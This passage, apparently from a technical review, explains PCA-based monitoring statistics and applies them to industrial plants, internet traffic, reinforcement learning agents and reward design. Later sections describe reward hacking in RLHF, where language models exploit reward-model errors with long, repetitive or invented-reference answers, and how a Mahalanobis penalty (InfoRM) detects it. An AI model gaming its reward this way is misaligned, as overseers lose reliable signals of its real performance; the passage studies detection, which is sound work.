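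The real loop's normal behaviour was also less regular. One part of the loop switched on and off during otherwise steady operation, and the autoencoder was much worse at detecting the oscillation while that part was running. A sodium flow sensor had drifted to a slightly negative reading, outside its permitted range, and caused most of the false alarms from the range alarms. Simulated data rarely include such flaws unless someone adds them.

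Counting detections by episode instead of by sample changed the conclusion for another disturbance, a series of valve changes that broke normal procedure. On the real loop, no detector flagged more than 10% of the altered samples, but there was at least one alarm in 196 of 204 episodes. If an episode lasts an hour, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce an alarm by chance in only about 11% of episodes. An operator would therefore probably learn that something was wrong, but would have little indication of how long it lasted.

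The test period lay within the training period, so the study did not measure how well the detectors work on later data. It compared altered readings with the original readings from the same period, which the models had been trained on. Blakely also set the limits on training data, which makes the reported false-alarm rates lower than they would be in use. Both problems probably favour flexible models, which fit their training data more closely. The classical detectors may therefore outperform the neural ones by more than the results suggest, but their own reported detection rates may be too high.

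Another limitation is that the readings were altered after they were recorded. In a working plant, controllers would react to a false reading and change other variables, which could make an attack easier or harder to detect. The attacks were also not designed to evade any particular detector, so Blakely treats the detection rates as upper limits on how often an attacker who can study the system would be detected.

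The results mainly apply to steady operation, which accounted for 96.4% of the segments in the real loop's record. The record included no startups or shutdowns. Blakely expects flexible models to overtake classical ones in plants that often change their operating conditions, where one fixed mean and covariance are no longer adequate. Other evidence also suggests PCA can compete with neural networks if engineers prepare the data well. Kravchik and Shabtai reported high detection rates for PCA on three public data sets of attacks on industrial control systems.

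A test on a simulator may still help an engineer choose which detectors to try. Blakely ranked ten detectors on each plant at the 0.1% false-alarm rate, and about 78% of the pairs of detectors were in the same order on both. But the agreement was weaker when the ranking used only the main test, and ten detectors are too few to establish the agreement firmly. The detection rates did not carry over, so an engineer would need to measure them on the plant's own data.

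### Internet traffic

*Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) applied the PCA residual to internet traffic. A large internet backbone has dozens of links between its routers, and the traffic on most of them rises and falls with the time of day, so a few principal components describe most of the variation. A sudden surge from one city to another affects only the links along its route, which breaks the usual pattern and raises the SPE. Lakhina and colleagues used Jackson and Mudholkar's limit to detect such surges, then looked for the route that best explained the residual. They reported high detection rates and few false alarms on data from two backbone operators.

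Ringberg and co-authors had more difficulty with the method in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007). Using a week of data from each of two backbones, they found that a small change in the number of retained components could greatly change the false-alarm rate. The results also depended on how they grouped the traffic before the analysis. Even when an alarm was correct, it was hard to identify the traffic that caused it, a problem similar to the smearing of contributions in a plant.

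They also found that a large anomaly could become part of the model's description of normal traffic. In the thermometer example, if the reference data contained 1,000 samples and the thermometers in one of them read more than 30 standard deviations from their means in opposite directions, that sample would make disagreement the direction with the most variance. A model with one component would then retain disagreement and drop agreement, so the SPE at Q would be 0. Errors this large are rare in a well-maintained plant and easy to remove, but internet traffic can surge to many times its usual level, and perhaps nobody has checked a week of recordings for attacks.

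Later work explained some of these problems and found others. Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May (2009), in *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, traced them partly to the correlation between successive measurements, which ordinary PCA ignores. Detection improved significantly when they included earlier measurements in the model, much as dynamic PCA does. In the same year, Rubinstein and co-authors showed in *ANTIDOTE* that an attacker who deliberately contaminated the reference data with moderate amounts of misleading traffic could make a later attack much harder to detect. A robust version of PCA was far less affected.

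Camacho, Pérez-Villegas and colleagues (2016), in *PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Network Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, argued that both Lakhina's group and its critics had overlooked much of the established practice in industrial monitoring. Engineers in chemical plants normally clean the reference data before fitting the final model, and they chart T-squared as well as the residual. These steps would address the contamination and reveal unusual traffic within the retained components, but they would not determine how many components to keep, a problem that Tamura and Tsujita also had with the Tennessee Eastman process.

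## How can a learning agent use the two statistics to notice unfamiliar states?

An agent can use the same procedure that engineers use in a plant, with few changes. Recorded states replace sensor readings, and an alarm means that the current state differs from those in the reference data. The simplest case is an agent whose policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, no longer changes.

### The procedure on a robot

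For example, a warehouse robot might slow down when its load is heavy. In its reference data, the load averages 45 kg with a standard deviation of 10 kg, the speed averages 1.4 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the two have a correlation of −0.9. The robot has carried 60 kg and has driven at 2 metres per second, but never both at once. Its designer could build a monitor for unfamiliar states in five steps.

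1. Choose reference states from conditions in which the designer trusts the agent. The full training record is often too broad, because an agent early in training wanders into states that it handles badly.
2. Decide what each observation contains: the state, the state and the action, or the whole transition from one state to the next.
3. Standardise the columns, fit PCA and choose the number of components. An action picked from a short list becomes a set of columns containing 0 or 1.
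4. Set the limits at a chosen false-alarm rate, using episodes left out of the fitting.
5. Calculate both statistics at every step, and trace the contributions when one of them crosses its limit.

With one component retained, the robot's model describes a single pattern, in which speed falls as load rises. At 60 kg and 2 metres per second, load and speed are both 1.5 standard deviations above their means. T-squared on the scores is 0, but the SPE is 4.5 against a limit of 0.66, so the state has the joint novelty of observation Q. At 75 kg and 0.2 metres per second, T-squared is 9.5, above its limit of 6.6, but the SPE is 0 because the load is heavier and the speed lower than usual in the proportion the pattern predicts.

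Load and speed each contribute 2.25 to the SPE of the first state. In a plant, an engineer would next look for a faulty sensor. On the robot, both readings may be correct, and the combination is the problem, because nobody has tested whether the robot can stop safely when carrying that much weight at that speed.

The example depends on the strong correlation between load and speed. Suppose instead that the robot divides its time equally among three kinds of trip: heavy and slow (60 kg at 1 metre per second), light and fast (30 kg at 2), and light and slow (30 kg at 1). Within each kind, the standard deviation is 9 kg for load and 0.3 metres per second for speed. The robot still almost never carries a heavy load fast, but the correlation over all trips is now only about −0.35. At 60 kg and 2 metres per second, the full T-squared is 4.4, well below its limit of 9.2, and the SPE is also below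 its limit. A separate model for each kind of trip would detect this state, because its T-squared is at least 11 under all three.

### Limits for steps and for episodes

Steps within an episode resemble one another, so the designer should keep whole episodes together when dividing the data. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) used 30 episodes to fit each detector, 20 to learn how its score normally changes during an episode, 20 to set the limit and 20 for testing.

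Most of the limits allow a 5% false-alarm rate per step, which suits comparing detectors but is too high for most uses. An episode of 500 steps would contain about 25 false alarms. If steps were independent, keeping 95% of episodes free of false alarms would require a rate of about 0.01% per step. An alternative is to record the highest score in each normal episode and set the limit from those values. This accounts for the similarity between steps, but 20 episodes provide only 20 values.

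*OperAItor* applies the full procedure to a language model agent that supervises a simulated chemical plant. Its PCA model has 23 components, fitted to 3,040 samples that include disturbances and reduced production rates. The theoretical 99% limit for T-squared was 42.1, but 1% of the reference values were above 67.9, so the framework uses the higher figure. For the SPE, the two limits were close, at 4.78 and 5.07. When the charts confirm a fault, the agent receives a list of variables ranked by their contributions to both statistics and can then propose actions such as starting a spare pump.

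Without the agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. With the agent and a further check on each proposed action, it stopped in five to eight scenarios for three of the four language models tested. Every version of the agent used the same PCA trigger, so these results do not measure how much the charts contributed.

### Matching existing detectors to the two statistics

Machine learning researchers call a novelty detector an out-of-distribution detector. Several common types correspond closely to the plant statistics.

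| Detector | Closest counterpart in a plant |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the state | Full T-squared (its square root) |
| Mahalanobis distance of an autoencoder's code | T-squared on the scores, with a curved surface |
| PCA reconstruction error | SPE |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | SPE, with a curved surface |
| Error of a learned dynamics model | Residual from predicting the next state from the state and action |

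The last type matters most for agents. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and its error is large when the world does not respond as usual. Suppose full braking normally slows the robot by 0.20 metres per second in one step, with a standard deviation of 0.02. On an oily floor, full braking slows it only from 1.50 to 1.42 metres per second. Both speeds are ordinary, and so is braking at 1.50, so neither the state alone nor the state and action together would raise an alarm. But the drop of 0.08 is six standard deviations below the predicted 0.20.

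For linear relations, this error is one part of the full T-squared of the transition. Let u be the state and action together, and v the next state. Then

T²(u, v) = T²(u) + e′ Sₑ⁻¹ e

Here e is the difference between v and its prediction from u by linear regression, and Sₑ is the covariance of e in the reference data. This is the decomposition of Mason, Tracy and Young, applied to two groups of variables instead of two single readings. The first term measures how unusual this combination of state and action is, and the second measures how unusual the result is. A detector that uses only the dynamics model's error omits the first term, so it can miss unfamiliar states where the next step is still easy to predict.

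Chemometricians, who had developed the plant statistics for chemical data, helped bring them to neural networks. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, fitted a flat surface to a network's features on its training data. They compared the distance to the surface, which is the square root of the SPE, with the Mahalanobis distance within it. In tests on images and text, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.074 higher on average for the distance to the surface, but the difference was not statistically significant. PCA reconstruction error on network features remains in use, for example in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

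Autoencoders can also benefit from using both statistics. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained each autoencoder on images of one handwritten digit and tested whether it could recognise the other digits as unfamiliar. The autoencoder trained on zeros reconstructed some other digits better than it did about half of the test zeros. These digits lay close to the curved surface the network had learned, but far from the part of it that zeros occupy. Adding the Mahalanobis distance of the code to the reconstruction error helped for eight of the ten digits. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 99.8% to 62.5% with eights as the normal class, but rose from 27% to 66% with fives, so the combination needs testing on the data in question.

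### A benchmark on LunarLander

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026. They trained one LunarLander policy, froze it and fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps. They then tested nine types of anomaly in 20 episodes each, with the anomaly starting a third of the way through the episode. Five types altered the recorded observations, for example by adding noise or a delay. The other four, such as a stuck engine control, acted during the flight, so the policy responded to their effects.

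The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a faulty step scores higher than a normal one. The table also includes the false-alarm rate when the limit is low enough to detect 95% of faulty steps, and the average delay before the first alarm at each detector's own limit. The longest possible delay was 334 steps.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Mean delay (steps) |
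|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model (PEDM) | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Windowed features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) uses several networks to generate possible next states and takes the smallest squared error among them as its score. It had the best average AUROC but the longest detection delay. Its limit was the highest score on a separate set of normal data, and many faulty steps stayed below that limit even though they scored higher than the corresponding normal steps.

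An episode has phases, like a batch in a reactor, so a single limit may be too strict in one phase and too loose in another. Some scores also rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. For example, the Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories separate, had an AUROC of 0.812 when the researchers labelled the later part of normal episodes as faulty. The comparison therefore used normal scores from the same step of a matching episode.

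The Mahalanobis distance did poorly, raising false alarms on 74% of normal steps at 95% detection. This is evidence against using the full T-squared alone on LunarLander states. It is weaker evidence against the usual pair of PCA charts, which were not tested. One likely reason is that a single ellipse fits the lander's states badly. The two contact signals are either on or off, and flying and standing on the ground are as distinct as the robot's three kinds of trip. A kernel density estimate, which does not assume an ellipse, did better.

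Windowed features, which summarise the last few steps by averages, spreads and changes, reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the anomaly that breaks correlations by shuffling some features over time. This anomaly is harder to detect with a distance calculated from single states, because a shuffled value often fits the others by chance. When one of two normally distributed features is shuffled, the full T-squared has an AUROC of about 0.76 if their original correlation is 0.9, but only 0.55 if it is 0.5.

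Shuffling also makes a feature jump from step to step. If successive values normally have a correlation of 0.99, shuffling makes the variance of their differences 100 times as large, which is easy to detect in a window of several steps. The score of 0.999 may reflect these jumps more than the broken relation between features. A contact signal that switched on in mid-air and stayed on would jump only once, so the benchmark does not measure how well windowed features would detect that fault.

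### What distances between states miss

The larger study by Mittag and colleagues, from November 2026, covered 15 detectors and six simulated tasks, including walking robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. It used ten separately trained policies for each task. The researchers chose the size of each anomaly before running any detector, so that they could not favour one method. The main results use only the four types of anomaly that met the researchers' requirements in all six tasks.

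Their new detector, ACTI, has two networks. One predicts the change in state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state. ACTI compares how well the two explain a transition, measures how far the result is from its normal value at that step of the episode, and averages this difference over the last 20 steps. Its mean AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, 0.861 for an autoencoder of the state and 0.827 for the Mahalanobis distance of the state. Including the action raised the mean AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance to 0.862.

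The backward network was unnecessary. A version with only the forward network had about the same AUROC and raised its first alarm two steps sooner, and the researchers recommend it. Of the other parts of the design they tested, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one gave the largest gain, raising AUROC by 0.040 at medium severity. This averaging accumulates evidence over time, as the MEWMA chart does in a plant. Adjusting for the step of the episode added 0.009 at medium severity, and including the action added 0.010 on average over all severities.

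Additional tests on LunarLander show which anomalies need information about the transition.

| Anomaly | Mahalanobis distance of the state | Autoencoder of the state | PEDM | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled features | 0.600 | 0.664 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
| Larger movements than normal | 0.545 | 0.589 | 0.790 | 0.805 |
| Gradual change in movements | 0.533 | 0.552 | 0.729 | 0.724 |
| Delayed observations | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.733 | about 0.68 |

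Delayed observations are the clearest case. Each one is a state that the lander was in a few steps earlier, so the distance between states detects them little better than guessing. A version of ACTI that ignored the actions did hardly better, at 0.517, because the delayed states still follow one another normally and are inconsistent only with the agent's current actions.

Distances between states can detect anomalies much better when the states have many related features. On a simulated humanoid with 45 state features, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.959 on the four main anomalies and 0.906 on shuffled features. This agrees with experience in industrial plants, where many redundant sensors make a broken relation easier to detect. A designer could reasonably start with the two PCA statistics on such a robot and add a dynamics model to detect faults in which each state looks normal.

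### Switching to a fallback controller

In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) propose replacing a learning agent's actions with those of a fallback controller when an alarm signals an unfamiliar state. The agent sets the strengths of 22 magnets that focus the beam in a simulated particle accelerator, and it acts quickly in familiar conditions. The fallback, called extremum seeking, searches for settings that improve a measured score. It is slower but does not need a model of the accelerator.

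Saxena and Scheinker trained an autoencoder on 680,000 simulated beam profiles to compress each profile from 16,000 numbers to three. At each step, the controller calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance of these three numbers from the centre of the training distribution. The agent stays in control while the distance is below a limit, and extremum seeking takes over when the distance exceeds it.

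For the test, Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet by up to a metre, which had never happened in training. Familiar profiles mostly had distances of about 2 to 4, and profiles with the magnet far from its usual place had distances of about 5 to 6. The monitor was not given the magnet's position, so the beam profile alone revealed the change. But the researchers left testing the complete controller for future work, so they have not shown that switching at this point improves the beam.

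If the three numbers followed the standard normal distribution that the method assumes, 99% of familiar profiles would have a distance below 3.4. The observed range extends beyond 3.4, so a textbook limit could raise many false alarms. Saxena and Scheinker treat the limit as something to calibrate on familiar profiles. They also found that compressing the profiles to two numbers gave a clearly non-normal distribution, which would make the Mahalanobis distance inaccurate.

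The switch uses the counterpart of T-squared but not the counterpart of the SPE. Reconstruction error also rose as the magnet moved, so it could have served as a second trigger. Without it, a beam profile of a new shape could receive an ordinary code, just as Q has a T-squared of 0 on the scores, and the agent would stay in control. The fallback is also not fully independent of the agent, because it starts from the magnet settings the agent recommends and optimises the same measure of beam quality as the agent's reward.

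### When the policy changes

The main difference between a plant and an agent is that the agent's policy creates part of the correlation structure. The robot's load and speed have a correlation of −0.9 because the policy slows the robot down for heavy loads, not because of a physical law. Suppose further training teaches the robot to choose its speed regardless of its load, while the averages and standard deviations stay the same. The SPE would then raise an alarm on about 42% of steps, although nothing in the warehouse has changed.

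Controllers have a similar effect in plants. They shift variation from the variable they control, such as a temperature, to the one they manipulate, such as a valve position. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) describes an example from MacGregor. Returning more of the condensed liquid to the top of a distillation column, called increasing the reflux, makes the product purer. But the plant's data showed a negative correlation between reflux and purity, because the controller and operators increased the reflux whenever purity was low.

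Engineers usually know when they have retuned or replaced a controller, and they can collect new reference data if the old data may no longer describe normal operation. But an agent that is still learning may change its policy thousands of times a day. The experiments on LunarLander, the other simulated tasks and the accelerator all used frozen policies, so they provide no evidence about monitoring an agent while it learns.

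The two terms of the transition's T-squared help distinguish a new policy from a changed world. A new policy can put the agent in unusual states or lead it to take unusual actions, which raises the first term. The policy does not change how much the robot slows when it brakes, so the second term should stay normal. If the second term rises while the state and action are familiar, the world or the robot's own hardware has probably changed. When both terms rise, the cause is unclear, because a learned dynamics model may be inaccurate in states where it had little data.

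This test works only if the dynamics model has learned the real effect of each action. In the distillation column, for example, a model that predicted purity from reflux alone would learn that more reflux makes the product worse. Its predictions could be accurate under the old controller and badly wrong under a new one. The same problem arises when an agent always takes the same action in a given state, because the effect of the action cannot be separated from that of the state. Plant engineers deliberately change an input and record the response to avoid this. A designer can include some random actions in the reference episodes where that is safe. Mittag and colleagues made 5% of actions random in the tasks with a short list of actions, but their policies were still so predictable that including the action improved detection only slightly.

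The designer should also record which policy produced the reference data and refit the first term after a major policy update. Automatic refitting can include faulty data in the reference and make the fault look normal, as it can in a plant.

### Which representation to monitor

As in a plant, none of these detectors can detect a change that leaves the monitored numbers the same. The robot's load and speed contain no information about a person standing in the aisle, so both statistics would be normal as the robot drove towards that person. Hand-made features have this weakness because their designer chose them before knowing what would be new. However, a contribution plot of features like load and speed is easy to understand.

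Learned features can cover more, since a network can start from the whole camera image. But a network trained for one task may discard whatever that task does not need, so one that only has to find the edges of the aisle could learn to ignore people. The same applies to the features inside a reward model.

Some of the discarded information may remain in directions with little variance. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) examined the final features of a network that sorts images into ten classes. The first few principal components explained almost all the variance. The remaining components helped to detect unfamiliar images, although they did not help with classification. This supports monitoring the residual and weighting it as MaRS does.

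Distance in a network's features need not match what a person would consider unfamiliar. Sjögren and Trygg trained a network on pictures of clothing with all the shoes removed. Most distance-based detectors recognised shoes as unfamiliar with areas under the precision–recall curve above 0.95, but they scored only 0.61 to 0.73 on handwritten digits, which look much less like clothing. In tests on colour photographs, features from early layers generally gave the worst results, and the second-to-last block did better than the last, but the first block was best for badly cropped pictures.

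An agent can instead use features that were not trained for any task. For Breakout, Mittag and colleagues used a fixed random projection to convert about 1,600 pixel values into 128 numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of the pixels. Such a projection cannot learn to ignore part of the image, but it also gives unimportant pixels as much weight as important ones, so a small but dangerous change may be hard to distinguish from harmless variation. ACTI's AUROC on Breakout was 0.909, its lowest on the six tasks.

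A designer can test a representation before relying on it by listing changes that would matter, adding each one to recorded episodes and checking whether the features leave their normal range. For the warehouse robot, this could mean placing a person in the camera images, wetting the floor in simulation and combining the heaviest load with the highest speed. If the features stay within their normal range, the designer needs another sensor or another layer of the network, because adjusting the alarm limit cannot restore the missing information.

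## Can they tell an agent when its reward should not be trusted?

An alarm from T-squared or the SPE means a state is unlike the reference data. The designed reward may still be right in that state, and it may be wrong in states that raise no alarm.

Suppose the warehouse robot is rewarded for each parcel it delivers, and its designer forgot that some parcels are fragile. At 45 kg and 1.4 metres per second, the robot is at the centre of its reference data and both statistics are 0, but it may be breaking glassware on a rough floor and still receiving full reward. If the robot instead monitors features from its camera, and painters change the colour of the aisles, the SPE may raise an alarm at every step, even though rewarding deliveries makes as much sense as before.

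The statistics can therefore warn about the reward only if it is wrong more often in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones.

### What a reward leaves undecided

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. In the paper's example, a designer expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt paths. Her reward encourages it to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. When the robot later meets lava, nothing in the reward discourages it from driving through.

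The method assumes that the true reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. It also assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w′φ)

- φ is the column of average feature counts when the robot follows the written reward in the training environment.
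- β is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards.

Bayes's rule turns this into a probability distribution over the true weights. If the training environment has no lava, the lava count in φ is 0 whatever reward Alice writes. Her choice is then equally likely under lava weights of −100, 0 and 100, so the written reward provides no information about the true lava weight.

The same problem arises when two features always occur together. In a second test, two sensors identified the terrain and always agreed during training. Only the sum of their weights affected the robot's behaviour, so the written reward gave no way to tell which sensor to trust. At deployment, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. This combination is the joint novelty of observation Q.

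Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot handles this uncertainty by drawing many possible sets of weights from the distribution and planning for the worst of them. They tested it on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell and no indicator for lava. It avoided lava much better than a robot that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

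This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) does this by asking the designer to compare possible rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines them as evidence about one true reward. The tests remain small, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still uses a grid of 12 by 12 cells.

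### When distance tracks reward error

Both statistics have a direct connection to reward error if the true reward is a weighted sum of the monitored features. Suppose that two rewards, with weights w and v, agree everywhere in the principal subspace. At a state x with residual e, they differ by

(w − v)′x = (w − v)′e

The difference is at most the length of w − v times the square root of the SPE. For example, one reward might equal the first of two correlated features and the other might equal the second. Both rewards are 1.5 at P, where the SPE is 0. At Q, one is 1.5 and the other is −1.5, and reference data along the diagonal cannot show which is right.

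T-squared measures a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose the designer scores n reference states and fits the weights by linear regression, and that the scores contain random errors with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the fitted reward at a new state is

σ √(1/n + T²/(n − 1))

Here T² is the full T-squared. With 100 scored states and σ equal to 1, the standard error is 0.10 at the centre, 0.18 at P and 0.68 at Q.

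These formulas cover errors caused by too little data. If the designer forgot about fragile parcels, the scores would contain the same mistake at every distance from the centre, so the formulas would not account for it.

### Monitoring what predicts the reward

An agent could try to avoid alarms about paint by monitoring only the variation that affects its reward. Plants do something similar with partial least squares (PLS), which relates process readings to measurements of the product. MacGregor and Kourti describe the procedure:

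1. Find the weighted sum of the readings that has the largest covariance with product quality. With a single quality measurement, each reading's weight is proportional to its own covariance with quality.
2. Subtract the part of the readings that this score explains.
3. Repeat with what remains, and use cross-validation to decide when to stop.

PLS can produce very different directions from PCA. Suppose product quality depends on how much heat the water loses between the two thermometers. The difference between their readings then predicts quality, so it becomes the first PLS component, although it accounts for only 5% of the variance. T-squared on that component is 45 at Q, whereas a one-component PCA model gives 0. Yu and Sun extend the idea to curved relations by sorting observations into slices by quality and comparing the slices' average readings.

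Engineers still use both charts with PLS. T-squared covers the variation that predicts quality, and the SPE covers the variation in the readings that the model leaves out.

For an agent, reward would replace product quality. If the colour of the aisles never predicted the robot's reward, colour would get a weight close to 0, and repainting the aisles would hardly affect T-squared. But a feature that was irrelevant in the reference data may matter later. If the robot collected its data at night, when nobody was in the aisles, the presence of people would not covary with reward and would get no weight.

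Using the designed reward also makes the method partly circular. Parcels may have varied in fragility throughout the reference data, but fragility would have no direct effect on a reward that ignores it. PLS would then give most weight to the features that the designer remembered and discard fragility. An SPE chart of all the features would reduce this problem, but it would bring back the alarms about paint. To detect the omission, the designer needs a measure of success other than the reward, such as customer complaints.

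### Optimising only where a model holds

Engineers also run PLS models in reverse to find process conditions that should give a desired product. This method is called model inversion, and *Systematizing product design by latent-variable modeling* (Arnese-Feffin, Facco and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Jaeckle and MacGregor's work in the late 1990s. In the simplest version, the engineer chooses a target quality, solves for the scores that predict it, and multiplies those scores by the loadings to get the process conditions.

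The SPE of the result is always 0 because the calculation builds the conditions from the scores alone, but T-squared can still exceed its limit. Suppose quality rises by one unit for each unit of the thermometers' agreement score, and the engineer wants quality to rise by 5. The solution puts both thermometers 3.5 standard deviations above their means. Its T-squared is 13.2 against a limit of 6.6, and the model has little evidence about water that hot.

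Later versions treat inversion as an optimisation problem, in which engineers can require the solution to stay within the model's limits:

maximise predicted quality, subject to T² ≤ τ² and SPE ≤ δ²

In the example, this limits the quality increase to about 3.5 and the water temperature to about 65 °C. In *General framework for latent variable model inversion for the design and manufacturing*, Tomba and Barolo (2012) aimed to replace the tailored approaches used in earlier applications with a common one. In a companion paper, *A general framework for latent variable model inversion*, Tomba, Facco and colleagues applied it to particles made by wet granulation, with constraints on both the inputs and the product. The limits also exclude improvements that lie outside past experience. In *Improved formulation of the latent variable model inversion–based optimization problem*, Facco and Barolo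 (2020) point out that engineers using existing methods must change the constraints to reach conditions unlike the original data.

How closely the limits fit the data can matter a great deal. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, trained neural networks to imitate a known function of two variables, using eight data sets of different shapes. They then searched for the lowest predicted value inside two kinds of boundary. One was the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take around the data points. The other was a learned boundary that can follow curves and exclude holes. The table shows the network's error at the chosen point for five of the data sets.

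| Shape of the data | Error within convex hull | Error within learned boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |

For the banana-shaped data, the search within the convex hull chose a point in the empty space beside the curve, where the network predicted −5.2 but the true value was about 3.3. Limits on T-squared and the SPE have the same weakness because they also enclose a region with no holes or inward curves. The learned boundary removed most of the error in the first three cases. Schweidtmann and colleagues also applied it to data from a sulphur recovery unit, but they could not check whether the recommended air flow would work because they had no physical model of the plant.

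Reinforcement learning more often uses a penalty than a hard limit on novelty. The penalty subtracts a multiple of a state's novelty from its reward, so it discourages all novelty, whereas a hard limit has no effect up to a threshold and rules out every state beyond it. However, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, even when that reward is wrong.

### InfoRM

Miao, Ding and colleagues tested such a penalty on language models in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (October 2025). Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fine-tune the model on example answers, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model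 learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, for instance by giving long, repetitive answers.

InfoRM is a reward model that compresses each answer into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, before scoring it. Training rewards the representation for information that predicts human preferences and penalises other information about the answer. Miao and colleagues calculated the mean and covariance of these representations for answers from the fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning. They then measured D, the Mahalanobis distance of each new answer's representation from that mean. During reinforcement learning, the language model maximises

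reward − γD

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers also tracked the share of answers whose distance was so large that normal variation would exceed it less than 1% of the time. They called this share the Mahalanobis outlier probability. To make the reference representations closer to normal, they first removed the extreme ones. This also shrinks the covariance, so more than 1% of ordinary answers may count as outliers.

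The tests covered Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they were too cautious, off target, or wordy and repetitive. Across 15 data sets, hacked answers were consistently much further from the centre than ordinary ones. The share of outliers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as hacking began. Straight-line distance, tested on one model and data set, did not clearly separate hacked answers from ordinary ones.

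GPT-4 also judged which of two models gave the better answers. The table shows how often Llama2-7B trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty won, tied and lost. The usual alternative, a KL penalty, discourages large changes in the probability of each word.

| Opponent's training | Helpfulness prompts: win / tie / lose | Harmlessness prompts: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8% / 29.3% / 10.9% | 65.8% / 27.8% / 6.4% |
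| Standard reward model, KL penalty | 66.3% / 24.1% / 9.6% | 42.8% / 41.1% / 16.1% |
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2% / 47.6% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 44.5% / 16.3% |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0% / 30.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 45.8% / 24.2% |

The third row shows the effect of the distance penalty alone. The penalty made little difference on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM alone had already removed the visible hacking, but helped more on harmlessness prompts. Across the four models, the penalised version won 35–44% of harmlessness comparisons against unpenalised InfoRM and lost 16–20%. Much of the advantage over the standard reward model therefore came from InfoRM itself.

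The outlier pattern did not appear in a standard reward model. Its latent space was more dispersed, and outliers there did not reliably indicate hacking. A designer therefore cannot expect a T-squared chart added to an existing reward model to detect hacking.

InfoRM's compression also has the weakness of PLS, because it discards information that did not predict preferences in the training data. If the people who ranked the answers never checked the references, InfoRM might discard the difference between real and invented ones. The distance would then fail to detect a model that learned to invent references. The method also has no counterpart of the SPE to monitor what the compression leaves out.

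Miao and colleagues justify the penalty by proving that it is equivalent to planning for the worst plausible reward. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the latent numbers, so its worst plausible error grows in proportion to the distance. Under this assumption, moving twice as far from the centre doubles both the penalty and any gain in reward. The best answer is therefore either at the centre or as far out as the model can reach, depending on γ. InfoRM's reward is a neural network, so this need not happen exactly, but it is a reason to choose γ carefully or to square the distance.

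The four models date from 2023 and 2024, have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and mostly answered single prompts. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked based on obvious faults of style and relevance. The results are good evidence that compression and a distance penalty can reduce such faults in small models. They are much weaker evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which can carry out long tasks and may find ways to earn reward that look like good work. The distance formula applies to a model of any size, but researchers need to test again for each model whether hacked behaviour lies far from the centre.

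### Errors inside the limits

An agent that maximises its reward while keeping both statistics within their limits will look for places where the reward is too high. The harm depends on the kind of errors it can find.

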